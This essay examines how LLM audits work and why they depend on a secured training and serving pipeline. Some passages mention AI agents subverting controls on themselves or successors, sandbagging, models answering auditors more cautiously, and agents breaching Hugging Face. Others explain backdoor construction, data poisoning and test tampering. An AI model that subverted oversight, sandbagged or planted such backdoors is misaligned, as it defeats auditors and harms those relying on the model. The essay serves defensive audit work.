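# Auditing Large Language Models, and Why a Secured Pipeline Comes First

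## What a model audit examines and what it takes on trust

In a model audit, a qualified party examines a large language model, and usually some of the company behind it, so that other people can rely on stated claims about the model without checking everything themselves. A large language model is a neural network that produces text a fragment at a time. Its architecture and its weights determine its outputs. The weights are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that the model acquires in training. Programmers don't write these numbers and can't read them like source code, which is much of the reason people want audits of models and why the audits are difficult.

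Suppose a hospital is choosing a model for its staff, and the vendor says the model "passed an audit". That phrase could refer to quite different events.

Testers may query a model from outside. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR queried the model through an API, an interface that accepts requests and returns answers. OpenAI also supplied the model's raw reasoning text and written answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the write-up.

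An audit may also be an accountant's examination of the vendor's controls. SOC 2 is a long-established examination of how a service company protects its customers' data. Its sponsors now offer it together with AIUC-1, a certification that adds technical tests of AI agents and repeats them every quarter. An audit may instead concern the law. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes auditors who, like accounting firms, verify a developer's safety protocols and legal compliance.

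Outsiders can also assess models by working inside the company for months. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups that would do so. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to study models during training, evaluation and internal use, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, which includes source code and training data. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo on grounds of security or intellectual property, and chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the work but finds that it falls short of the employee-level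 access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

The hospital would learn something from any of these, but none of them alone would show that the model later answering its staff is the one that was examined.

"Audit" has no settled meaning. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reported in September 2026 that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. Later that month several large AI companies signed a White House accord that commits them to outside assessment but does not define who may carry it out. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake a narrow finding for a broad endorsement. She runs a firm that sells accredited assessments, so she stands to gain from stricter rules about assessors, but the problem is an old one. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, take the term "expectations gap"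 from financial auditing, where the public tends to believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors see their job as more modest.

### From collected text to a served answer

An auditor could examine a model's pipeline, meaning the systems and people that collect the data, train the model, store its weights, test it and serve it to users.

Data collection comes first. Developers gather text from the public web, obtain more from partners, collect what users and paid trainers write, and increasingly add synthetic data generated by other models. Filters then remove junk and, ideally, anything malicious. Outsiders see little of this. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquires data for the o3 and o4-mini models. OpenAI's disclosure names only broad kinds of source.

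In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, across trillions of fragments, and the training software slightly adjusts the weights after each batch. The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights. The pre-trained model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a useful one, using example answers and then reinforcement learning, in which human raters or automatic graders reward some outputs over others. Post-training data is smaller in volume and mostly private. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, suspect that developers vet it less carefully than web data for these reasons.

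The weights then go into storage, as files. Someone with permission to write to that storage can replace them.

Testing runs through a test harness, the software that gives the model its tasks, runs its actions and scores the results. Outside testers usually come in at this stage, often before the model is finished. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the dates of such tests. The firm SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 over eight days in April 2026, and the UK's AI Security Institute received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before its launch. For GPT-5, OpenAI also gave testers versions with fewer safety mitigations. Such versions are useful because a model's refusal of a dangerous request gives little evidence of whether it could have fulfilled it, but they also make the tested model different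 by design from the shipped one.

Serving is the last stage. The developer loads the weights onto many machines and adds content filters, sometimes a router that picks between several models, and a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally do not see. An attacker can do damage at this stage without changing the weights. For example, Banerjee and Aarne describe a malicious system prompt that contains the trigger for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when that trigger is present.

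### Evaluation, verification and audit

Brundage and colleagues offer definitions that clear up much of the hospital's confusion. The paper's several dozen authors include staff of METR, Apollo and other organisations that assess models, so the vocabulary comes largely from assessors.

An evaluation is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of an AI model or system, or of the organisation that operates it. For example, METR runs models through a suite of software tasks to see how long a task they can complete.

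Verification means checking whether one specific claim, commitment or property is true. A developer might state how much computing power it used for a training run, and a verifier would compare that figure with the data centre's logs.

In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and uses that evidence to assure others that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Brundage and colleagues cite as an early example METR's review of a report by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, on the risk of sabotage by its models. They place that review on the lowest of their four proposed assurance levels, but they also write that frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not exist at the end of 2025, so they seem a little unsure what counts as an audit.

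An auditor needs a claim or a standard to check a model against, whereas METR can measure a model that no one has made claims about. An audit is no more useful than the claim it checks. Brundage and colleagues imagine a company that claims only that it "thought about safety before deploying this system". An auditor could confirm this claim, but doing so would not help anyone.

They also warn against what they call an abstraction error, which is drawing a conclusion about the whole after examining one component in isolation. They want auditors to examine the entire company, including its governance and hardware. A model audit is narrower, but an auditor who ignores how the model was produced makes the same error.

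### The weights, the lineage and the behaviour

An auditor of a model has three things to examine, and each answers a different question.

To check that the weights file is the approved one, the auditor computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes, and compares it with the hash the developer recorded for the approved model. A match doesn't show that the model is harmless, because if an attacker planted a backdoor before the developer recorded the hash, the backdoored file will still match. A tester who has only API access can't make this comparison. The API that METR tested was probably running the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it.

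A model's lineage is the record of which data, code and earlier models went into it, and in what order. Earlier models are included because a compromised model that writes synthetic training data may pass its faults on to its successors. Even a perfect lineage cannot show that the data, code and models were safe. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack named Phantom Transfer, in which a language model judged the training data. Researchers told this judge how the attack worked and what behaviour it would produce, but it still failed to filter out the poisoned examples. An auditor could therefore have the complete poisoned dataset and find nothing wrong with it.

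The remaining subject of the audit is the model's behaviour. With black-box access, the auditor gives the model inputs and studies the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the weights and internal activity. Testing cannot show what the model does with inputs that nobody tried, and a backdoor with an obscure trigger is designed to exploit that limitation. Banerjee and Aarne think black-box tests are unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors, and are more hopeful about white-box methods.

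Even without an attacker, a model may also answer auditors differently from other users. Krywko reports an experiment in which the research group Transluce kept the tasks the same and varied the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but the answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Auditors are rather like AI lab employees, so they may get more cautious answers too.

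These gaps only partly overlap, so one check can catch some of what another misses. Comparing hashes shows whether two files are identical, which no amount of testing can do, and testing may reveal a fault that came from data that looked harmless. But an auditor who skips one of the three checks has to take someone's word for what it would have covered.

### Alteration and theft

Information security separates confidentiality, which means nobody has obtained what they should not have, from integrity, which means nobody has altered what they should not have. Most work on securing model weights concerns confidentiality. Banerjee and Aarne point to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND on who might steal weights and how to stop them, and know of no equivalent framework for integrity.

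Theft and tampering affect an audit differently. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original unchanged, so the audit's findings about it remain true. An attacker can tamper with a model without copying anything out, and a control that watches for large outgoing transfers will then miss the attack. Tampering matters even when the weights are openly published and there is nothing to steal, because someone could alter a copy before it reaches the person downloading it.

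Some controls protect against both theft and tampering, such as limits on who can log in to the training cluster. Preventing theft can also help prevent tampering, because an attacker who has stolen the developer's data filters can write poisoned data that passes them. But a developer with excellent defences against theft may still have no record of who last modified its post-training data, so an auditor should not accept evidence about theft protection as evidence about tampering protection, or the reverse.

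Banerjee and Aarne divide integrity attacks into sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, and subversion, which makes it act for the attacker. Ordinary performance tests will often catch sabotage. Subversion is harder for an auditor to detect, because a subverted model can perform well except when it is acting for the attacker.

### Who could tamper

Outsiders are the most obvious potential attackers. Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely of all to attempt an integrity attack, because they have the money, skill and motive. They consider criminal gangs unlikely to try, because ransomware is more profitable. Some outside attacks need no break-in. In 2025, a researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" placed malicious text in public code repositories. According to Banerjee and Aarne, DeepSeek's R1 model was trained on that text, and its safety rules became easier to bypass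 with prompts. He could not control whether the text would survive filtering, which is the usual weakness of this approach.

An engineer who works on post-training can read the filters and then write data that gets past them. Such an insider may be working for a foreign government or may just have a grievance.

Banerjee and Aarne count executives among the insiders, but the developer's management poses a separate problem for an auditor. Senior managers can override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. They also typically hire the auditor and decide what the auditor sees. In the emissions fraud that Banerjee and Aarne cite as a precedent, Volkswagen defeated a test of its own product. An audit that relies on management's statements can't protect against misconduct by management, even if the auditor is honest.

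The last group is AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, including much of the coding inside AI companies. An agent with goals its developer did not intend might interfere with the training of its successor. Banerjee and Aarne thought current models probably couldn't do this, but they expected that to change soon. In July 2026, after they wrote this or at about the same time, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach makes it hard to treat unauthorised action by agents as hypothetical, though it doesn't prove that agents tamper with training. Apollo's work at OpenAI partly aims to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors.

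Auditors also use AI agents. The outside researchers who investigated the breach had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to agents. Mother Jones quotes the researchers as saying that the agents' judgement was "significantly worse" than that of human researchers.

### The order of the work

The order of an audit follows from what each step has to assume.

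1. Settle the claim. The auditor and the developer write down what the audit is to establish, about which model, and against which standard.
2. Check the pipeline. The auditor finds out who could have changed the data, code, weights or tests, and whether a change would have left a trace. The controls that matter here are mostly ordinary security hygiene, such as access limits, change approval and protected logs.
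3. Identify the weights. Without a fixed file, later findings have nothing to attach to.
4. Trace the lineage, from the identified file back through post-training and pre-training to the data. Gaps in the record also suggest where testing should concentrate.
5. Test the model, by its behaviour and, where access allows, by its internals.
6. Protect the test. Tasks must not leak, and nobody with an interest in the result should be able to alter the harness or the scores. In practice this work begins before the first task runs.
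7. Confirm what is served. The auditor checks that users receive the model that went through the tests, with the surrounding software the audit assumed, and repeats the check for as long as the claim is supposed to hold.

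## Why a clean result depends on a secured pipeline

Suppose an auditor examines the hospital's model and returns a clean result, meaning that the auditor reports no fault. The hospital would like to conclude that nobody has tampered with the model. Tampering here is any secret or unauthorised change to the data, code, weights, tests or served system. Whether the hospital can conclude this depends on how well the developer secured the pipeline beforehand, for the following reasons:

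1. An audit concerns one object. The auditor examines a particular weights file, or whatever answers at a particular API, and the findings apply only to that.
2. The auditor relies on records that other people made, such as the hash of the approved file, the list of training data and the log of changes.
3. The auditor uses tests, which work properly only if nobody with a motive to cheat has seen the tasks or can edit the scores.
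4. Someone who tampers with the pipeline can swap the object, forge the records, or read or alter the tests.
5. So any doubt about the pipeline is also a doubt about the clean result.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Banerjee and Aarne describe the swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and puts it in place of the legitimate weights. They worry less about cruder edits, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise. Developers routinely record the model's error at each checkpoint, so they would notice a sudden drop in quality, but a well-made replacement need not cause one.

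Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) argue in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* that developers rarely bind their claims about training to the files those claims describe. Without this binding, someone can attach an honest record to the wrong model. A developer binds a claim by signing a statement that includes the file's hash, so nobody can move the statement to a different file undetected. The paper proposes a design and reports no experiments, so it provides no evidence of how common such forgery is.

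Anyone who can read a test's tasks in advance can train a model to behave well on them, and anyone who can edit the scores can produce a clean result without that training.

### The chance of tampering after a clean result

Let p be the chance, before the audit, that someone has tampered with the model. Let d be the detection rate, the chance that the auditor exposes tampering when there is some. Assume for now that the auditor never raises a false alarm. The auditor returns a clean result either because someone tampered and the auditor missed it, with probability p(1 − d), or because nobody tampered, with probability 1 − p. By Bayes' rule, the chance of tampering after a clean result is:

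p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Here are three cases, with inputs that are only illustrations:

| Chance of tampering before the audit (p) | Detection rate (d) | Chance of tampering after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.52% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 0.08% |

The 4.0% can be checked with 1,000 hypothetical models from equally insecure pipelines. Attackers have tampered with 50 of them. The auditor catches 10, and the other 40 are among the 990 models that get a clean result. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that the hospital's model was tampered with only from 5% to 4%. An auditor who catches 90% of the tampered models would leave only 5 among the 955 with a clean result, or about 0.5%.

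The lowest figure in the table comes from a weak auditor and a good pipeline. To get from 5% to 0.08% by testing alone, an auditor would have to catch about 98.5% of all tampering.

Poor security raises p, and it can also lower d. Suppose an auditor would normally catch 90% of tampering, but the attacker has read the tests and trained the model to pass them, so the rate falls to 20%. The chance that the model was tampered with despite a clean result then rises from 0.52% to 4.0%, even though p is still 5%.

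A test also can't catch an attack that happens after it. Suppose half of the 50 attackers strike before the test and the other half strike afterwards, by swapping the weights that the developer serves. Even a perfect tester catches only the first 25. The other 25 compromised models are among the 975 with clean results, or about 2.6% of them. Because the tester is already perfect, only controls on what happens to the file after the test can reduce that figure.

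The formula is more useful for comparing options, such as spending money on more tests or on better access controls, than for giving the hospital a number it can rely on. Successful tampering stays secret, so p is hard to estimate, and measured detection rates mostly come from backdoors that researchers planted themselves.

### Why a fault stands when a clean result may not

Others can confirm a fault even if the pipeline wasn't secure. Suppose the auditor discovers a phrase that makes the hospital's model recommend a dangerous dose. Anyone with the same copy can enter the phrase and see the result, even if someone forged the logs or too many engineers had access. No comparable test can confirm a clean result, because it depends on what the model does with inputs that nobody tried.

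The fault is in the tested copy, but the hospital may be using a different one. The auditor may also not know whether an attacker or an ordinary training mistake caused the fault.

The auditor does have to be able to demonstrate the fault, because an alarm from a statistical detector is much weaker evidence. If p is 0.1%, d is 20% and the detector also flags 1% of untouched models, only about 2% of its alarms are due to tampering. False alarms also make a clean result slightly less informative, because fewer untouched models receive one.

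A developer therefore can't use its own poor security to dismiss a demonstrated fault, but a customer can reasonably discount a clean result because of it.

### A strong thesis and a weaker one

The strong thesis is that a clean result means nothing without a secured pipeline. Wheeler comes close to this for ordinary software in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), where he writes that an attacker who controls a certain tool can render source code evaluations "worthless". The weaker thesis is that poor security reduces the value of a clean result by an amount one could calculate from p and d.

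The strong thesis is correct if d in the formula is zero, because a clean result then leaves p unchanged. If d is 20%, a clean result is still evidence, though weak. So the disagreement is about whether d can realistically fall to zero or close to it. An old lecture about compilers and a more recent theorem about neural networks both describe situations where it might.

### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

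A compiler turns human-readable source code into an executable that the machine runs. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) explained how to hide a backdoor in a compiler so that it doesn't appear in any source code.

His trick works because programmers often write a compiler in its own language and use the old version to compile the new one. Information can then survive in the executable after it has disappeared from the source. Thompson's harmless example is the symbol "\v", which stands for the vertical tab character. A programmer writes the character's code, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it once. After that, the programmer can replace the number with "\v". The number 11 no longer appears in the source, but each new compiler gets it from the previous one.

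Thompson passed on a backdoor in the same way. He changed the C compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second change, which made the compiler insert both changes into the new executable whenever it recognised its own source. He compiled this version once and then deleted both changes from the source. Someone could now read every line of the login program and the compiler, find nothing wrong, recompile both, and still have the backdoor.

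For an auditor who only reads source code, d against this attack is zero. Thompson concluded that no amount of reading source code protects people from code they have reason to distrust. He added that the same trick would work at lower levels, down to the instructions built into the processor, and suggested that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more.

The parallel with language models is loose but useful. The training data and code correspond to the source, and the weights to the executable. An auditor could read all of the data and still miss a change to the training software. A compromised model that writes its successor's training data resembles Thompson's compiler.

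Thompson was too pessimistic about compilers, though. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed and formally proved a check that Henry Spencer had sketched in 1998. It requires a second, trusted compiler. In the simple case of a compiler that compiles itself, it goes like this:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the suspect compiler, and see whether the same executable comes out. A malicious compiler can pass this step, but a failure shows that the tester doesn't control everything that affects the output.
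2. Compile the same source with the trusted compiler. The result will contain different bits from the suspect executable, but it should behave as the source specifies.
3. Use that result to compile the source again.
4. Compare the new executable with the suspect one, bit for bit.

The suspect compiler plays no part in steps 2 and 3, so it can't interfere with them. If the files match, the source accurately describes the suspect executable. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers. The files matched exactly for GCC, a large compiler in wide industrial use, and differed for a small compiler that someone had deliberately corrupted.

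The method reduces the trust required but doesn't remove it. The second compiler may even contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect this comparison, so an attacker would have to subvert both compilers in a coordinated way. A match also doesn't show that the source code is harmless. Wheeler recommends running the check on isolated machines rebuilt from trustworthy media, which amounts to a small secured pipeline for the audit itself.

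He also found that step 1 often fails because many organisations don't record enough to rebuild their own executables, so the check can fail even without an attacker.

Auditors can't simply repeat this with a language model. The comparison needs a process that gives the same output every time, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that training normally doesn't.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

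*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) considers a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that here sorts loan applications into approvals and refusals. The company is dishonest and keeps a secret key, which lets it alter any application very slightly so that the classifier approves it. The paper examines whether the bank could find out.

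If the bank can only query the classifier, it can't detect the company's backdoor, which uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and other people can check the signature but can't forge one. The company builds a signature checker into the classifier. The checker treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. Ordinary applications contain no valid signature, so the classifier behaves normally. When an application does contain one, the checker sets the output. To trigger the backdoor by testing, the bank would have to forge a signature.

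The proof assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. It applies to any classifier, however the company trained it. The construction doesn't hide the checker from someone who inspects the network, but even that person couldn't find an input that triggers it.

The other theorem is much stronger but covers far fewer models. Here the bank has the weights and the training data, and still no efficient method can tell a backdoored classifier from an honest one. The main version concerns networks with a single layer of units between input and output, which compute:

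h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

Here x is the application, and ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the matching entry of gᵢ. The gᵢ and bᵢ are random numbers that the company draws at the start and never changes. Training adjusts only the wᵢ. A dishonest company draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution with a secret direction built in. Telling the two distributions apart without knowing that direction is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on these problems being hard. Because the company knows the direction, it can add the same small change to any application to shift each cosine by half a turn. This flips the sign of each cosine and therefore the decision.

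The company has run the prescribed algorithm on the bank's data and tampered only with the random number generator. So if the bank demands proof that the right algorithm ran on the right data, it will get a valid proof and a backdoored classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the bank could supply the random numbers itself or have several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. These are controls on the pipeline, and no efficient inspection of the finished classifier could replace them. They help mainly when the company provides only computing power. If the bank also relies on the company to design the training, the problem is considerably harder, and the paper leaves it open.

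The theorem doesn't show that a deployed language model could contain such a backdoor. Language models have many layers, and training changes the random numbers they start from. For this reason, Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept, and they don't know whether the hidden direction could survive further training. They prove that the signature backdoor can survive it, but an inspector with the weights might detect that backdoor. The theorem also describes a very careful attacker, and real attackers may be less careful.

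The result about queries seems more relevant to current practice. It is a theorem about classifiers, but a dishonest developer could plausibly put the same signature check into the software that serves a language model. A tester with only API access, such as METR when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, would then be in the bank's position.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, sets a limit on attacks of this kind. He considers attackers who control only the labels of poisoned examples, meaning which response goes with each training input. If training on those examples can teach a model the rule for recognising triggers, then a defender with as many labelled examples can recover the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it either. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, attacker and defender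 both succeeded when the secret rule was simple and did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

This is less reassuring for auditors than it sounds, because the defender needs the weights and a supply of inputs that already trigger the backdoor, which usually means that someone has found it. But Kaneko also lists the routes by which an attacker could still hide a rule cryptographically. Two of them are the randomness of training and direct changes to the weights, both of which a developer can control with good security. Another is training inputs that the attacker has specially optimised, which are harder to keep out.

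The strong thesis is therefore right about some combinations of attack and audit: reading source code to detect Thompson's compiler attack, querying an API to detect a signature backdoor, and using any test to detect a swap made afterwards. For an auditor who has the weights and is looking for cruder backdoors, the evidence supports only the weaker thesis. The strong thesis is also too strong for faults that nobody is hiding. The bank can measure its classifier's ordinary accuracy quite easily on held-out data, provided it has the right file.

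### Objections

A developer can tamper with its own model without breaking through its access controls. Suppose p is 5%, with 4% from outsiders and ordinary staff and 1% from management. Perfect access controls run by management would remove the 4% and leave the 1%. I think this objection succeeds against any version of the argument in which "secured" means secured by the developer alone. Some controls have to bind the developer as well. For example, an outside party can keep the hashes, and the auditor can use tests the developer has never seen. Wheeler similarly suggests that, when checking compilers, the trusted compiler could be one its owner never releases. Brundage and colleagues address this concern in their assurance levels, which rise from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification meant to withstand deception by the company.

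The weaker thesis only requires p to be low, which answers another complaint, that security is never complete. If the auditor checks the weights with hashing software, someone has to check that software, and then the processor it runs on. Wheeler uses "trusted" to mean that people have justified confidence in something for a particular purpose, and he gains confidence by adding different checks that an attacker would have to defeat together.

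Using one system to check another helps more when the two are independent. Wheeler discusses an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. He replies that a deliberate, self-copying backdoor is very unlikely to turn up by accident in two compilers. That reply is weaker for language models, because models trained on the same public web may have learned from the same poisoned data. This could limit Banerjee and Aarne's proposal that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check each other's work. Banerjee and Aarne accept that certainty may never be possible, so they also want users to monitor and restrict models after deployment.

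Poisoned public data is harder to deal with, because the attacker needs no access to the developer and a small amount of text may be enough. Login limits and protected logs do little to reduce this part of p, though they do protect the data filters, which an attacker could otherwise study or replace. Banerjee and Aarne recommend planting known malicious samples to check that the filters still catch them. Even a developer with excellent security may have trained on poisoned text, and Tan and colleagues accept that integrity checks alone can't rule out backdoors. A secured pipeline makes a clean result more credible, but it can't replace testing the model.

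Audits are one way people discover poor security, and Brundage and colleagues include a company's information security practices among the things an audit should examine. An audit can therefore start before anyone has checked the security. The auditor can test the model first, and a serious fault found in the first week may save everyone the rest of the work. But the auditor can't say what a clean result is worth until someone has examined the pipeline. Some of the security also has to exist before the auditor arrives. An auditor who visits in June may discover that nobody logged changes to the post-training data in January, but can't recreate the log. The developer can start logging for its next model, but p for the current one will stay uncertain.

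## Choosing the claim, the level of assurance and the auditor's access

Before the auditor tests the hospital's model, the auditor and the developer have to agree on what the audit should establish. The claim "the model is safe" is too vague for any result to refute. If the auditor got the model to break into a simulated hospital network, the developer could reply that the shipped product has filters, that real networks are harder to break into, or that "safe" only meant safe for patients.

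Evidence could refute a claim like this one: "With its safety filters off, and with the tools and time limits in the annex, the model with this hash completes fewer than 10% of network-intrusion tasks of the kind in this test set." Suppose the auditor draws 40 such tasks and the model completes eight. If the tasks are independent, a model with a true success rate of 10% would complete eight or more only about 4% of the time, so the result is evidence against the claim. The threshold should be set before the test, because a developer who had seen this result could raise it to 25%.

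The claim's wording also determines what access the auditor needs. A tester with only an API could count the completed tasks but would have to take the developer's word for the hash and for the filters being off.

The abstraction error is judging a whole by one of its parts. Brundage and colleagues list four forms of it, which make a useful checklist for writing claims. A company runs many models, so the claim should name one. Settings change, so it should specify the filters, prompts and tools. Harmless parts can combine into something dangerous, so the test should include the tools the hospital will connect. A company may defend its public API well but store its weights carelessly, so a claim about the API shouldn't be treated as a claim about storage. The paper also recommends that every finding state its conditions and lapse when they no longer hold.

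Apollo Research has done this for its work at OpenAI. Mowshowitz reproduces the four claims it will assess, which concern "subversion", meaning a model covertly working against its developer. One claim is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which a single logged attempt would refute. Another is that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. That claim is harder to refute until someone specifies which monitor should detect the reasoning and how often.

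### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how far they can rely on an audit. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI (general-purpose systems within about a year of the best) and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Feasible when (January 2026 estimate) | What auditors still assume |
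|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already | The company's statements are largely true |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | Samples are representative, and the company isn't actively deceiving them |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
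| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | Nobody has an unknown evasion technique or an unknown way to break well-studied cryptography |

At level 1, the auditor queries several versions of a model through an API, reads its reasoning text and can switch safety filters on and off. The company supplies written statements and an organisation chart, and the auditor interviews key staff. The auditor also runs private tests for dangerous abilities and does some red-teaming (attacking the system to find weak points). The auditor can find abilities that standard tests bring out, such as writing working exploit code, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. The auditor won't find abilities that take sophisticated prompting to bring out, practices that differ from what the documents describe, or anything the company hides. METR's June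 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol roughly fits this description.

If the developer says that only ten people can modify the weights, a level 1 auditor mostly has to believe it. The auditor therefore has little independent basis for estimating p, the chance that someone tampered with the model before the audit.

A level 2 auditor gets partial access to the model's internals, along with samples of training and testing logs, some of the training data, records of past incidents, and the developer's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. The auditor reruns a sample of the developer's tests, interviews staff in several departments, and looks for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. The auditor also checks whether the statistical signatures of the tested and deployed models match. These checks can expose negligence, cherry-picked results and basic failures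 of security controls. They can miss whatever lies outside the samples, including systems the company never mentioned, and they aren't designed to catch sophisticated fraud.

At level 3, auditors can inspect the weights of every model, all the training data, the relevant internal messages and any decision they choose. Software continuously checks for changes in behaviour and for undisclosed training runs. The auditors should be able to detect most concealment, but they rely on that software, so an attacker who controls it, or an insider who can edit its logs, could give them a false record for years. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical party would not rely on level 3 when the stakes are very high.

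Level 4 is modeled on arms-control treaties, in which each side expects the other to cheat. Several independently selected teams make unannounced inspections, destroy sample chips to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. The logs use cryptography that exposes any later edit. Such an audit should detect even fairly small hidden training runs. Governments would probably have to take part.

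The paper's dates look optimistic. By late November 2026, several assessments had features of level 2, such as months on site, access to some training data and conversations with staff. But according to Mowshowitz, none of the work OpenAI has announced checks whether the company follows its own safety practices, so none of it fully fits the level. METR's work at Anthropic comes closer, since METR is allowed to report on the company's practices and incidents. Level 3 by early 2027 seems unlikely, because both companies still withhold material that a level 3 auditor would be entitled to see. However, the paper made its dates for levels 3 and 4 conditional on large investments starting soon.

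### The same cyber test at level 1 and level 2

Go back to the claim about network intrusion, and suppose this time that the model completes none of the 40 tasks. A model with a 10% success rate would fail all 40 only about 1.5% of the time, so the result supports the claim. At level 1, the auditor could write:

> In three weeks of testing through an API, the model completed none of 40 network-intrusion tasks. The developer told us that the filters were off and that it will release this model.

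At level 2, the auditor could write:

> In our own checks, the model completed none of 40 network-intrusion tasks with the filters removed. We found no sign of sandbagging, and we got similar scores when we reran the developer's cyber tests. The deployed model's statistical signature matched that of the tested model.

Both sentences are invented but follow the paper's descriptions. The 1.5% is the same at both levels. The extra months and several hundred thousand dollars don't make the test more precise, but they let the auditor check two things that the level 1 auditor accepted from the developer. If the hospital's main worry is that 40 tasks are too few, it would do better to ask for more tasks at level 1.

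Neither sentence covers kinds of task that nobody included. The level 2 auditor also assumes that the developer didn't prepare the sampled records for the audit.

### How much access developers gave in 2026

Evaluators and developers have no standard terms for access, so they negotiate each engagement separately. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Each developer let METR test its most capable internal model or models and read the raw reasoning text. They also shared non-public information on how they used and monitored AI internally.

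In July and August, the safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine its system for monitoring agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

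Anthropic went further in October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

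Two CNA reports differ on what Anthropic withholds from METR. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. According to *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic may instead redact customer data, privileged information and "certain model architecture details" from METR's publications. The difference is large for an auditor, who can base a conclusion on architecture documents it has read but can't quote, but has to trust the developer about documents it has never seen.

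OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 are narrower. Apollo will see selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after post-training, and the two plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

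Critics complain that OpenAI chooses which employees assessors may question and, in many cases, approves each member of the assessors' teams, as Mother Jones reports. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed in October. Mowshowitz quotes three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, who argue that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things.

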